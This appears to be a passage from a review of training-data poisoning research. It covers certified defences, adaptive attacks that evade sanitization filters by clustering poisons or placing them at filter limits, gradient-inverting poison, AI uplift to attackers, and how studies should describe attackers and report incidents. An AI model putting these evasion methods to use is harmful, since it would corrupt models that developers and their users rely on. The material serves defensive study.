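An added example lands in one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 160 models vote "dog" and 60 vote "fish", then 49 poisons can't change the result, because even if each one switched a vote from "dog" to "fish", "dog" would still win by 111 to 109. This holds whether someone typed the poisons by hand or computed them. The drawback is that each model learns from only 0.4% of the data and every prediction requires running 250 models.

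The proof covers only the poisons in $\mathcal{A}$. Fifty poisons could produce a tie in this vote, and an attacker who can add thousands is far outside the guarantee. In the number classifier, the proof assumes that the attacker adds only points labelled A. If class B has nine points with a mean of 4, and the filter checks only class A, one false B at 14 moves the threshold to 2.5. A proof that a defence is safe against tiny pixel changes, if it assumes correct labels, offers no protection from a worker who mislabels half the pictures.

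Koh and colleagues report a real example involving a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier work had proved that two filters together would keep small amounts of poison from doing much harm. Consistent with this proof, their attack with 3% poison barely affected the classifier. But an earlier attack with 30% poison had raised the error by 39 percentage points.

This matters because many worst-case papers assume an attacker with a lot of knowledge but little access. Some real attackers, such as the labellers who sabotaged their employer's data, have the opposite. A defender can deal with this by basing $\mathcal{A}$ on the access real attackers have, then assuming the attacker has perfect knowledge of how to use it. The argument for studying stronger attackers still holds, but it only justifies worst-case studies whose set of attacks includes the crude ones.

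Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't justify some of the threat models that it might seem to support. Kerckhoffs let the defender keep a key secret. A company's private training data could serve a similar purpose, so the principle doesn't require assuming that the attacker has it. But training data makes a poor key, because many people handle it and a company can't easily replace it after a leak.

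### Attackers who know the filter

Defences that work against known attacks can fail once attackers adapt to them. Koh and colleagues tested this on data sanitization, which means removing suspicious examples before training. They chose five automatic filters:

- one removes examples that are far from the average of their class
- one measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages
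- one removes examples that a preliminary model fits badly
- one removes examples that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data
- one removes examples that have no close neighbours.

Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks, and none got past the filters. A developer who stopped testing there would have concluded that the filters worked. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters.

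One trick is to put the poisons close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. For two common kinds of linear classifier, this clustering provably doesn't weaken the attack. If a spread-out set of poisons can produce a certain model, copies of two points can produce the same one, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed. Adding a little random noise keeps a defender from spotting the copies.

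Clustering the poison doesn't get it past filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data hardly moves an average. Against these filters, the program searches for the most harmful poison within the filter's limit, like the poison placed exactly at the limit in the number example.

| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, despite the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
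| Positive or negative film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s or 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The experiments also showed that increasing regularization as a defence can make a model easier to poison, even though regularization limits how strongly the model responds to any single example. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* explains that filters generally assume poisons lie far from the clean data. An attacker who knows this can place poisons closer to the clean data.

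Critics' best reply is that adapting takes information that poisoners rarely have. Koh and colleagues' attacker could see the test set, whereas someone who posts poison on the web may never find out that a filter removed it. A filter that stops all current attacks is worth having, even if a researcher with the test set can beat it.

Real attackers do adapt when they can, as the people who uploaded malicious model files did to get past Hugging Face's scanner. Some adaptations don't require computing gradients. Someone who posts hundreds of reworded copies of the same false claim gives each copy close neighbours without trying to. There is therefore a strong case for testing defences against attackers who know about them, whether their attacks are crude or optimized.

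### Finding out what is possible

Worst-case research can also show whether an attack is possible. For years, published attacks on overall accuracy had only made neural networks somewhat worse, and nobody had used poisoned examples to make one completely useless.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that an attacker with extraordinary access can ruin a model by poisoning its training data. The paper starts from a known attack on federated learning and similar systems, in which a malicious device can ruin the shared model by sending the server a false gradient. It tests whether pictures and labels can do the same damage, even though an attacker has much less freedom in choosing a picture than in choosing a gradient.

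In the version that worked best, the attacker first estimates the average honest gradient $g$ and its spread $\sigma$, using data similar to the victim's. The attacker then aims for

$$g^{\text{atk}} = g - z\,\sigma$$

and chooses $z$ to push the victim's training as far off course as possible. The result can stay close enough to the honest gradients to pass as one of them. Finally, a program searches for pictures and labels that would produce this gradient and adds them to the batch of examples the model is about to learn from. The attacker does all this again at every training step.

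The attacked model was a small image network that sorted photographs into ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. When 1% of each batch was poisoned, training collapsed in three of four runs.

To do this, the attacker had to know the model's parameters at every step and how the training procedure updated them. The attacker also needed a dataset similar to the training data and the ability to insert newly computed poison throughout training. Bouaziz and colleagues hid only the clean examples in each batch from the attacker. The poisons had to be valid image files, but they didn't have to look like real photographs, and the attack got weaker when they did.

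It is hard to think who this attacker could be, because someone who can read the parameters and insert data at every step has already broken into the training process and could probably damage the model directly. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that white-box attackers in general probably have easier ways to do harm.

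The attack also failed against Adam, a very common method of updating a network during training. With 1% poison, the network's best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20%, it fell to 62.1%, and the network took 22 passes through the data instead of four to reach its best result.

The experiment was still useful because it showed that individual examples can be strong enough to wreck a neural network, and that an ordinary training choice gives some protection. Other researchers can now remove its assumptions one at a time. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest replacing the victim's parameters with those of a surrogate model and limiting how often the attacker can compute new poison. Targeted attacks developed this way, but this kind of attack may not. Until it does, the 1% figure isn't an estimate of the risk to an ordinary developer.

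### From MD5 to Flame

Attackers may also catch up with researchers. The best-known example comes from cryptography and involves MD5, a method of turning a file into a short fingerprint. Software companies used to sign the fingerprint to show that a file was genuine, which is safe only if nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of different inputs with matching MD5 fingerprints. In 2008 another academic team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

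In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program found mostly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a forged Microsoft certificate that relied on an MD5 collision. Microsoft was still using MD5 in one of its licensing services years after warnings that it was insecure.

Flame shows that an attack can go from academic demonstration to real malware within a few years, and that defenders can waste the time in between. It doesn't show how often this happens. People remember Flame because the prediction came true, and a fair estimate would also have to count the academic attacks that nobody ever used. Flame also doesn't show that criminals learn from papers. The cryptographer Marc Stevens found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so they probably had skilled cryptographers of their own and the backing of a state.

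Poisoning differs from forgery in two ways that weaken the comparison. A poisoner can't be sure that a poison will work on someone else's model, whereas a forger can check on their own computer that two fingerprints match. MD5 forgery was also easier to defend against, because better fingerprints already existed and companies only had to switch to them, while training data from the web has no such replacement.

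A better precedent for falling costs comes from poisoning research itself. Koh and colleagues' slowest attack took 286 minutes to raise the spam filter's error to 17%. Another of their attacks did it in 27 seconds, without the graphics processor that the slow one used. It starts by choosing a bad set of parameters, $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, for the victim to learn. In simplified form, training settles on these parameters if the gradients of all the examples cancel out there:

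$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) = 0$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on one example. Once the attacker has chosen the parameters, the clean sum is fixed, so the attacker only has to find poisons that cancel it, without working out how an entire training run would respond to each change. The method works for simple classifiers but not for neural networks. Still, it made an attack more than 600 times faster without better hardware, and a defender who had relied on the attack being slow would have lost that protection.

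### Does AI make expertise cheaper?

The main obstacle to making an optimized poison is skilled work rather than computer time. Somebody has to train a surrogate, write the optimization code and fix what goes wrong, and AI agents can now do a good deal of this kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But their success depended heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Agents can also be expensive, and some OpenAI researchers used $23,000 worth of them in a day.

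*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On the paper's mostly software-related tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

An agent can check whether a poison works on a surrogate by training the surrogate and seeing whether it misclassifies the target, and can try again as many times as needed. Models are weaker at tasks that require more judgement, such as choosing a profitable target and guessing how the victim filters data. When METR, the organization that ran these tests, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot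 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a rough idea of the savings. People had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If a poisoner's $20,000 of preparation fell by the same factor, the break-even price in the previous section's example would drop from $100 to about $56 per item. However, the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI, or whether either could turn a novice into an expert.

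Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, warns against reading too much into benchmarks. Naam looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the figures from OpenAI's own work. This is a good reason not to expect agents to run a whole poisoning campaign alone. But a poisoner may only need help with the coding, and OpenAI's figures from real work also show fast improvement.

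None of these tests involved poisoning. AI also makes crude poison easier to produce, as the false medical articles showed, and it can help defenders inspect their data. An attacker still has to get the poison into the training data, for example by bribing a labeller or getting a page past a developer's filter. The late-2026 evidence makes it risky to assume that only specialists will be able to compute poisons, but it doesn't show that attackers will prefer computed poisons to crude ones.

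### What worst-case defences cost

The critics' best argument is about money and time. Raff and colleagues ask when a company should replace its ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model that attackers can't easily fool. Robust models are usually less accurate. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its predictions are under attack, and a mistake caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one. If every attack fools the ordinary model and no attack fools the robust one, their model implies that switching pays only if the loss of accuracy $z$ satisfies

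$$z < \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}$$

If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its predictions are under attack, and an attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake, a company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to make the model robust. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit rises to 8.7 points. These limits leave out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be more than 100 times higher for a robust model.

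The formula makes sense for evasion, but we can't conclude much about poisoning from it. Raff and colleagues set $p$ at about zero for poisoning, based on their own judgement, and call such attacks unrealistic or impractical for the average company. Yet one poisoned dataset can affect every prediction a model makes. Raff and colleagues also left Tay out of their case studies because people had attacked it by hand, and excluding crude attacks makes poisoning look rarer.

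Raff and colleagues' practical advice is better than their estimate. They recommend attaching a digital signature to each example and its label, so that later tampering shows, and keeping old versions of the data to return to after an attack. These measures cost little compared with a robust model. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that they don't stop a dishonest labeller or catch a picture altered before the company collected it. The signatures they recommend are a product of worst-case thinking, because they follow Kerckhoffs's principle and stay secure even if the attacker knows how they work, as long as the key stays secret.

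Research time is also limited. A team that spends a year on an attacker with full access to a training run can't spend it testing how well real filters work against false labels. Carlini cared less about whether a defence is robust than about whether researchers learn something new from it, and asked for assumptions that are true in practice but that few people have studied. By that standard, the experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues was worth doing once, but a tenth paper with the same attacker and a slightly higher success rate would be harder to justify.

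Raff and colleagues accept that laboratory threat models help people understand what models can and can't do. They want this research to continue, with more realistic tests alongside it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of each kind of research to do and whether a company should spend money on the results.

### What would change the argument?

Researchers can justify any study by assuming an attacker nobody has seen. If no attacks appear, they can say that the attackers are still learning or haven't been caught. To avoid this, both sides would have to say in advance what evidence would count against their views.

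The clearest evidence for preparing now would be optimized poison in a company's training data, along with the attacker's code or some other proof of how they made it. Researchers could get weaker evidence sooner by giving people with no machine learning background an AI agent and a small budget, and asking them to poison a test model protected by realistic filters. If these people did more damage with optimized poison than others did with crude poison on the same budget, expertise would no longer be much of a barrier.

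For the critics, the best evidence would be a search that could have found optimized poison and didn't. Suppose auditors examine $n$ training sets chosen at random, and would detect optimized poison in a share $d$ of the sets that contain it. If they find none, then with 95% confidence the share of all training sets that contain such poison is below about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

With 1,000 training sets and a detection rate $d$ of 50%, the limit is 0.6%. The auditors would have to measure $d$ by planting optimized poisons of their own and counting how many they found. Otherwise, finding no poison could just mean that they can't recognize it.

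Free tools provide another test of whether attackers need optimized poison. As long as making it requires a specialist, its absence may only show that it is too difficult or expensive. If tools as easy to use as Nightshade stay available for years and people who want to do harm still choose crude poison, that explanation becomes less convincing, and the critics' view that attackers don't need optimization becomes more likely.

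## How should a poisoning study describe its attacker?

Readers can learn little about what an attacker knows from the label "black-box". *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compares two studies of evasion. The black-box attacker knows every feature the model uses in one study, but has only the raw data in the other. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning, lists many kinds of black-box poisoning. They differ in whether the attacker has the victim's training data or only similar data, and whether the attacker gets feedback during training, after release or never.

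"White-box" is also vague when the attacker makes the poison before the victim's model exists. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an attacker who knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training method.

### The FAIL framework

Suciu and colleagues replace the two labels with four sets of questions, whose initials spell FAIL:

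- Features: which properties of an example does the model use, and which of them can the attacker read?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of model, how it trains and its parameters?
- Instances: which of the victim's training examples does the attacker have, and are they enough to train a good surrogate?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

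For example, neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes someone attacking a commercial malware detector. The detector's architecture may be public and its training data private, and the attacker may know some of its features (such as the system calls a program makes) but not others (such as a reputation score).

Suciu and colleagues tested a clean-label attack called StingRay while varying what the attacker knew and could change. Against an Android malware detector, StingRay copies a few features from a malicious app into harmless ones, so the detector learns to associate those features with harmless apps. Against an image classifier, it works much like feature collision. The table shows how often each attack worked on the attacker's surrogate and on the victim's model. The victim figures count only attacks that first worked on the surrogate.

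| What the attacker lacks | Malware: surrogate | Malware: victim | Images: surrogate | Images: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 78% | 70% |
| Knowledge of some features (80% for malware, 39% for images) | 79% | 3% | 87% | 63% |
| The exact algorithm (the model's settings for malware, its depth for images) | 38% | 35% | 83% | 65% |
| Part of the training set (90% for malware, 30% for images) | 69% | 27% | 73% | 68% |
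| Control over some features (about 60% for malware, 25% for images) | 32% | 32% | 83% | 78% |

Two papers could both describe a "black-box" attack on this malware detector and report success rates of 35% and 3%, depending on what the attacker didn't know. The attacker who knew only a fifth of the features would also have greatly overestimated the attack's success, because the poison worked on the surrogate 79% of the time. Missing knowledge mattered much less on images.

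FAIL leaves out some things that matter for poisoning. Leverage covers an example's features but not its label, because Suciu and colleagues assume that someone else assigns the labels, so a dishonest labeller has no leverage under this definition. The framework also has no dimension for cost or for how the poison reaches the model. In the image experiments, poisons made up 4, 16 or all 32 of the pictures in a training batch, whichever worked best, but someone who posts pictures on the web couldn't control how many end up in a batch.

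### What a study should state

A useful description combines FAIL with the practical details it omits:

1. **Who the attacker is.** The study should say what the attacker wants and whether they are an outsider, a customer, a supplier or an employee. Grosse and colleagues point out that research usually treats access as present or absent, while companies give different people different levels of it.
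2. **How the data enters training.** This includes who collects and labels it, what filters it passes through, and how much of the poison survives.
3. **What the attacker knows, and how they learned it.** An attacker may have downloaded the victim's base model, bought the product or worked for the company. If the attacker is guessing, the study should also test wrong guesses.
4. **How much human effort the attack took.** Researchers can record the hours they spent, including failed attempts, along with the skills and computing time they needed.
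5. **How well a crude attack does with the same access.** It should face the same filters and have the same number of poisons and the same control over labels.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly. Suciu and colleagues needed their modified apps to keep the label "harmless", so they built 19,632 and submitted them to VirusTotal. Some of the original apps had been reclassified as malware since the dataset was made. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% kept the label.

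Studies of crude attacks need these details too. Khan and Abusaqer, whose backdoor was a white square, leave it to future work to test an attacker who controls only part of the training pipeline or a developer who checks the data before training.

### One attack, restated twice

Suppose a paper reports a clean-label attack that makes an image classifier misclassify one chosen photograph. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and has "10% of the data". This could mean that the attacker can read 10% of the training images or can alter them. If it means altering them, the attacker gets 5,000 poisons in a set of 50,000 images.

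| | Original study | Outsider who posts images | Insider who labels images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Every pixel, as the model receives it | Pixels before the developer resizes the image | The images on the labelling screen |
| Algorithm | Known architecture | A guess based on popular public networks | Probably unknown |
| Instances | Not stated | Similar images from the web | The images assigned to them |
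| What they can change | Pixels in 10% of the images | Pixels in the images they post | Labels on up to 10% of the images |
| Human effort | Not stated | Building the attack and getting images collected | Very little, but they could lose their job |
| Crude attack to compare | None | Ordinary photographs that resemble the target | Wrong labels chosen by eye |

The outsider can't count on a fixed share of the data. If they post 1,000 images, the developer might collect half of them, keep 80% of those after filtering and give 90% of the remainder the label the attacker wants. That leaves 360 poisons, or about 0.7% of the training set. To get 5,000 in, the outsider would have to post about 14,000. (These rates are invented, and a real study would have to measure or vary them.)

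The experiments would vary the number of images posted and run the images through a realistic collection process, including resizing and compression. People who don't know which images are poisoned would label them all. The surrogate model would train on separately collected images, and at least one victim model would use an architecture the attacker hadn't considered. If the attacker doesn't control the target file, the test should also use new photographs of the target object. For comparison, the researchers would post the same number of unaltered photographs, or photographs with a faint copy of the target added in an image editor.

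If the developer takes labels from captions, the outsider can mislabel examples by writing false captions. The attack is then no longer clean-label, and the crude version becomes much stronger.

An insider who labels images could plausibly poison 10% of the training data, because one of ten labellers might handle that share. But the insider can't alter pixels, so the original attack is impossible. The researchers would have to test wrong labels instead, comparing random ones, ones on images that look like the target, and ones chosen with a surrogate model to do the most harm. Only the third kind requires any knowledge of the model under attack.

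Quality checks would matter more than architecture. Suppose three people label each image as one of two classes and the majority wins. If honest labellers make independent mistakes on 5% of images, an insider's wrong label wins about 10% of the time, so an insider who votes wrongly on 10% of the images gets only about 1% of them all mislabelled. Or suppose each image has one labeller, but 5% of the images are hidden checks with known answers. An insider who mislabels 20 images has a 36% chance of missing every check, while one who mislabels 200 has almost no chance. An insider who faces such checks has a reason to compute which few labels would do the most harm, while one who doesn't may not need to.

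### Reporting worst-case and realistic results together

A study can report results for both the strongest attacker and a realistic one, as long as it doesn't use one result to support a claim about the other. In the notation of the previous section, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of poisons an attacker is able to insert, $H$ is the harm they do and $B$ is a proven limit,

$$H(P_{\text{tested}}) \;\le\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{A}} H(P) \;\le\; B$$

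The worst case is at least as bad as the result of any attack a study tests. A failed attack doesn't prove the model safe, even if the attacker has perfect knowledge, because a better attack may exist.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Optimized attack with full knowledge | At least this much harm is possible |
| Certified limit | No poison in the set can do more harm than this |
| Optimized attack with realistic knowledge and access | A skilled attacker in this position could do about this much |
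| Crude attack with the same access | Someone without special skills could do about this much |

The difference between the last two results shows what optimization adds, and comparing the full-knowledge attack with the realistic one shows how much the defender depends on secrecy. A company that keeps most of its malware detector's features secret could reasonably find StingRay's 3% success rate somewhat reassuring, but it should expect the risk to rise if the full list leaks.

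A certificate must also cover the kind of access the attacker has. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses one threat model with separate limits on changes to content ($\epsilon$) and to labels ($\nu$). Setting $\nu = 0$ gives a clean-label attacker, like the outsider in the example, and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives one who only flips labels, like the insider.

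Average success rates can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 pictures of planes classified as each of nine other classes, with eight trials for each combination of picture and class. With poison making up 1% of the training data, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training were usually harder to attack, so a defender can find the most vulnerable pictures without running an attack.

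Xu and colleagues recommend evaluating attacks on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case, though these are the worst case for the attacker, not the defender. An attacker who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one, so the success rate on easy targets is the better measure of that threat. An attacker who needs one particular photograph misread may face a hard target. A study should specify who chooses the target and report the full range of results.

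### Collecting descriptions of real attackers

Researchers can choose more realistic threat models only if victims record what real attackers did. Bieringer and colleagues designed a scheme for reporting such attacks after interviewing twelve specialists in 2024. It covers where the training data came from, who had access to the data and the model, what defences were in place, what method or tool the attacker used, and whether there is evidence of intent.

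The scheme also separates incidents from the vulnerabilities behind them. This helps decide whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, a question that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises. If a hundred companies train on the same poisoned dataset, they can report a hundred incidents linked to one vulnerability.

People seem able to use the scheme fairly consistently. Three of its designers independently described five incidents with it, and their answers overlapped by 71% on average (the topics they shared as a percentage of all the topics they recorded). ChatGPT's answers overlapped with the human ones by only about 55%. However, five incidents is a small test, and people who didn't design the scheme might agree less.

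The scheme's definition of an incident requires harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A backdoor that a developer finds before releasing a model doesn't count, though the developer could perhaps report it as a vulnerability. Such discoveries matter because they might include the carefully hidden poisons missing from public records. *AI Security Priorities* recommends collecting near misses as well as incidents.

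Official reporting forms are less detailed so far. In March 2026 the European standards organization ETSI published two parts of a standard. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes how organizations can find and share each other's reports. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a general report with 30 fields, eight of them required. Optional fields record whether the incident was linked to the training data and whether it was intentional, but none records what the attacker knew, what access they had or what the attack cost.

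Bieringer and colleagues say that ETSI based its standard on their scheme, but Part 2 of the standard mainly follows an OECD framework. A planned third part, on security, may include more of their questions. ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, highlights the first two parts but not the third. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* describes a proposal for another international reporting standard.

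Larger incident databases won't do much to show how real attackers poison data unless they record these details. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 entries from about six months of the AI Incident Database. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable output for 36, supply-chain problems for seven, and all other categories for the remaining nine. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a classification with a category for data poisoning, but a count of entries in that category wouldn't show how many of the poisons were optimized. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), databases built from news articles also lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need.

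Longer forms would add to the burden on companies. Early users already found Bieringer and colleagues' scheme bureaucratic, and some didn't have the information it asked for or didn't want to share it outside the company. For poisoning, the most useful addition would be a copy of the poisoned examples, which companies could share privately with trusted investigators. The investigators could retrain a small model with and without the examples, compare the examples with the output of known tools, and test whether a crude attack would have worked as well. Some optimized poisons would still look like ordinary data, so the report should also include any code or messages that show how the attacker made them.
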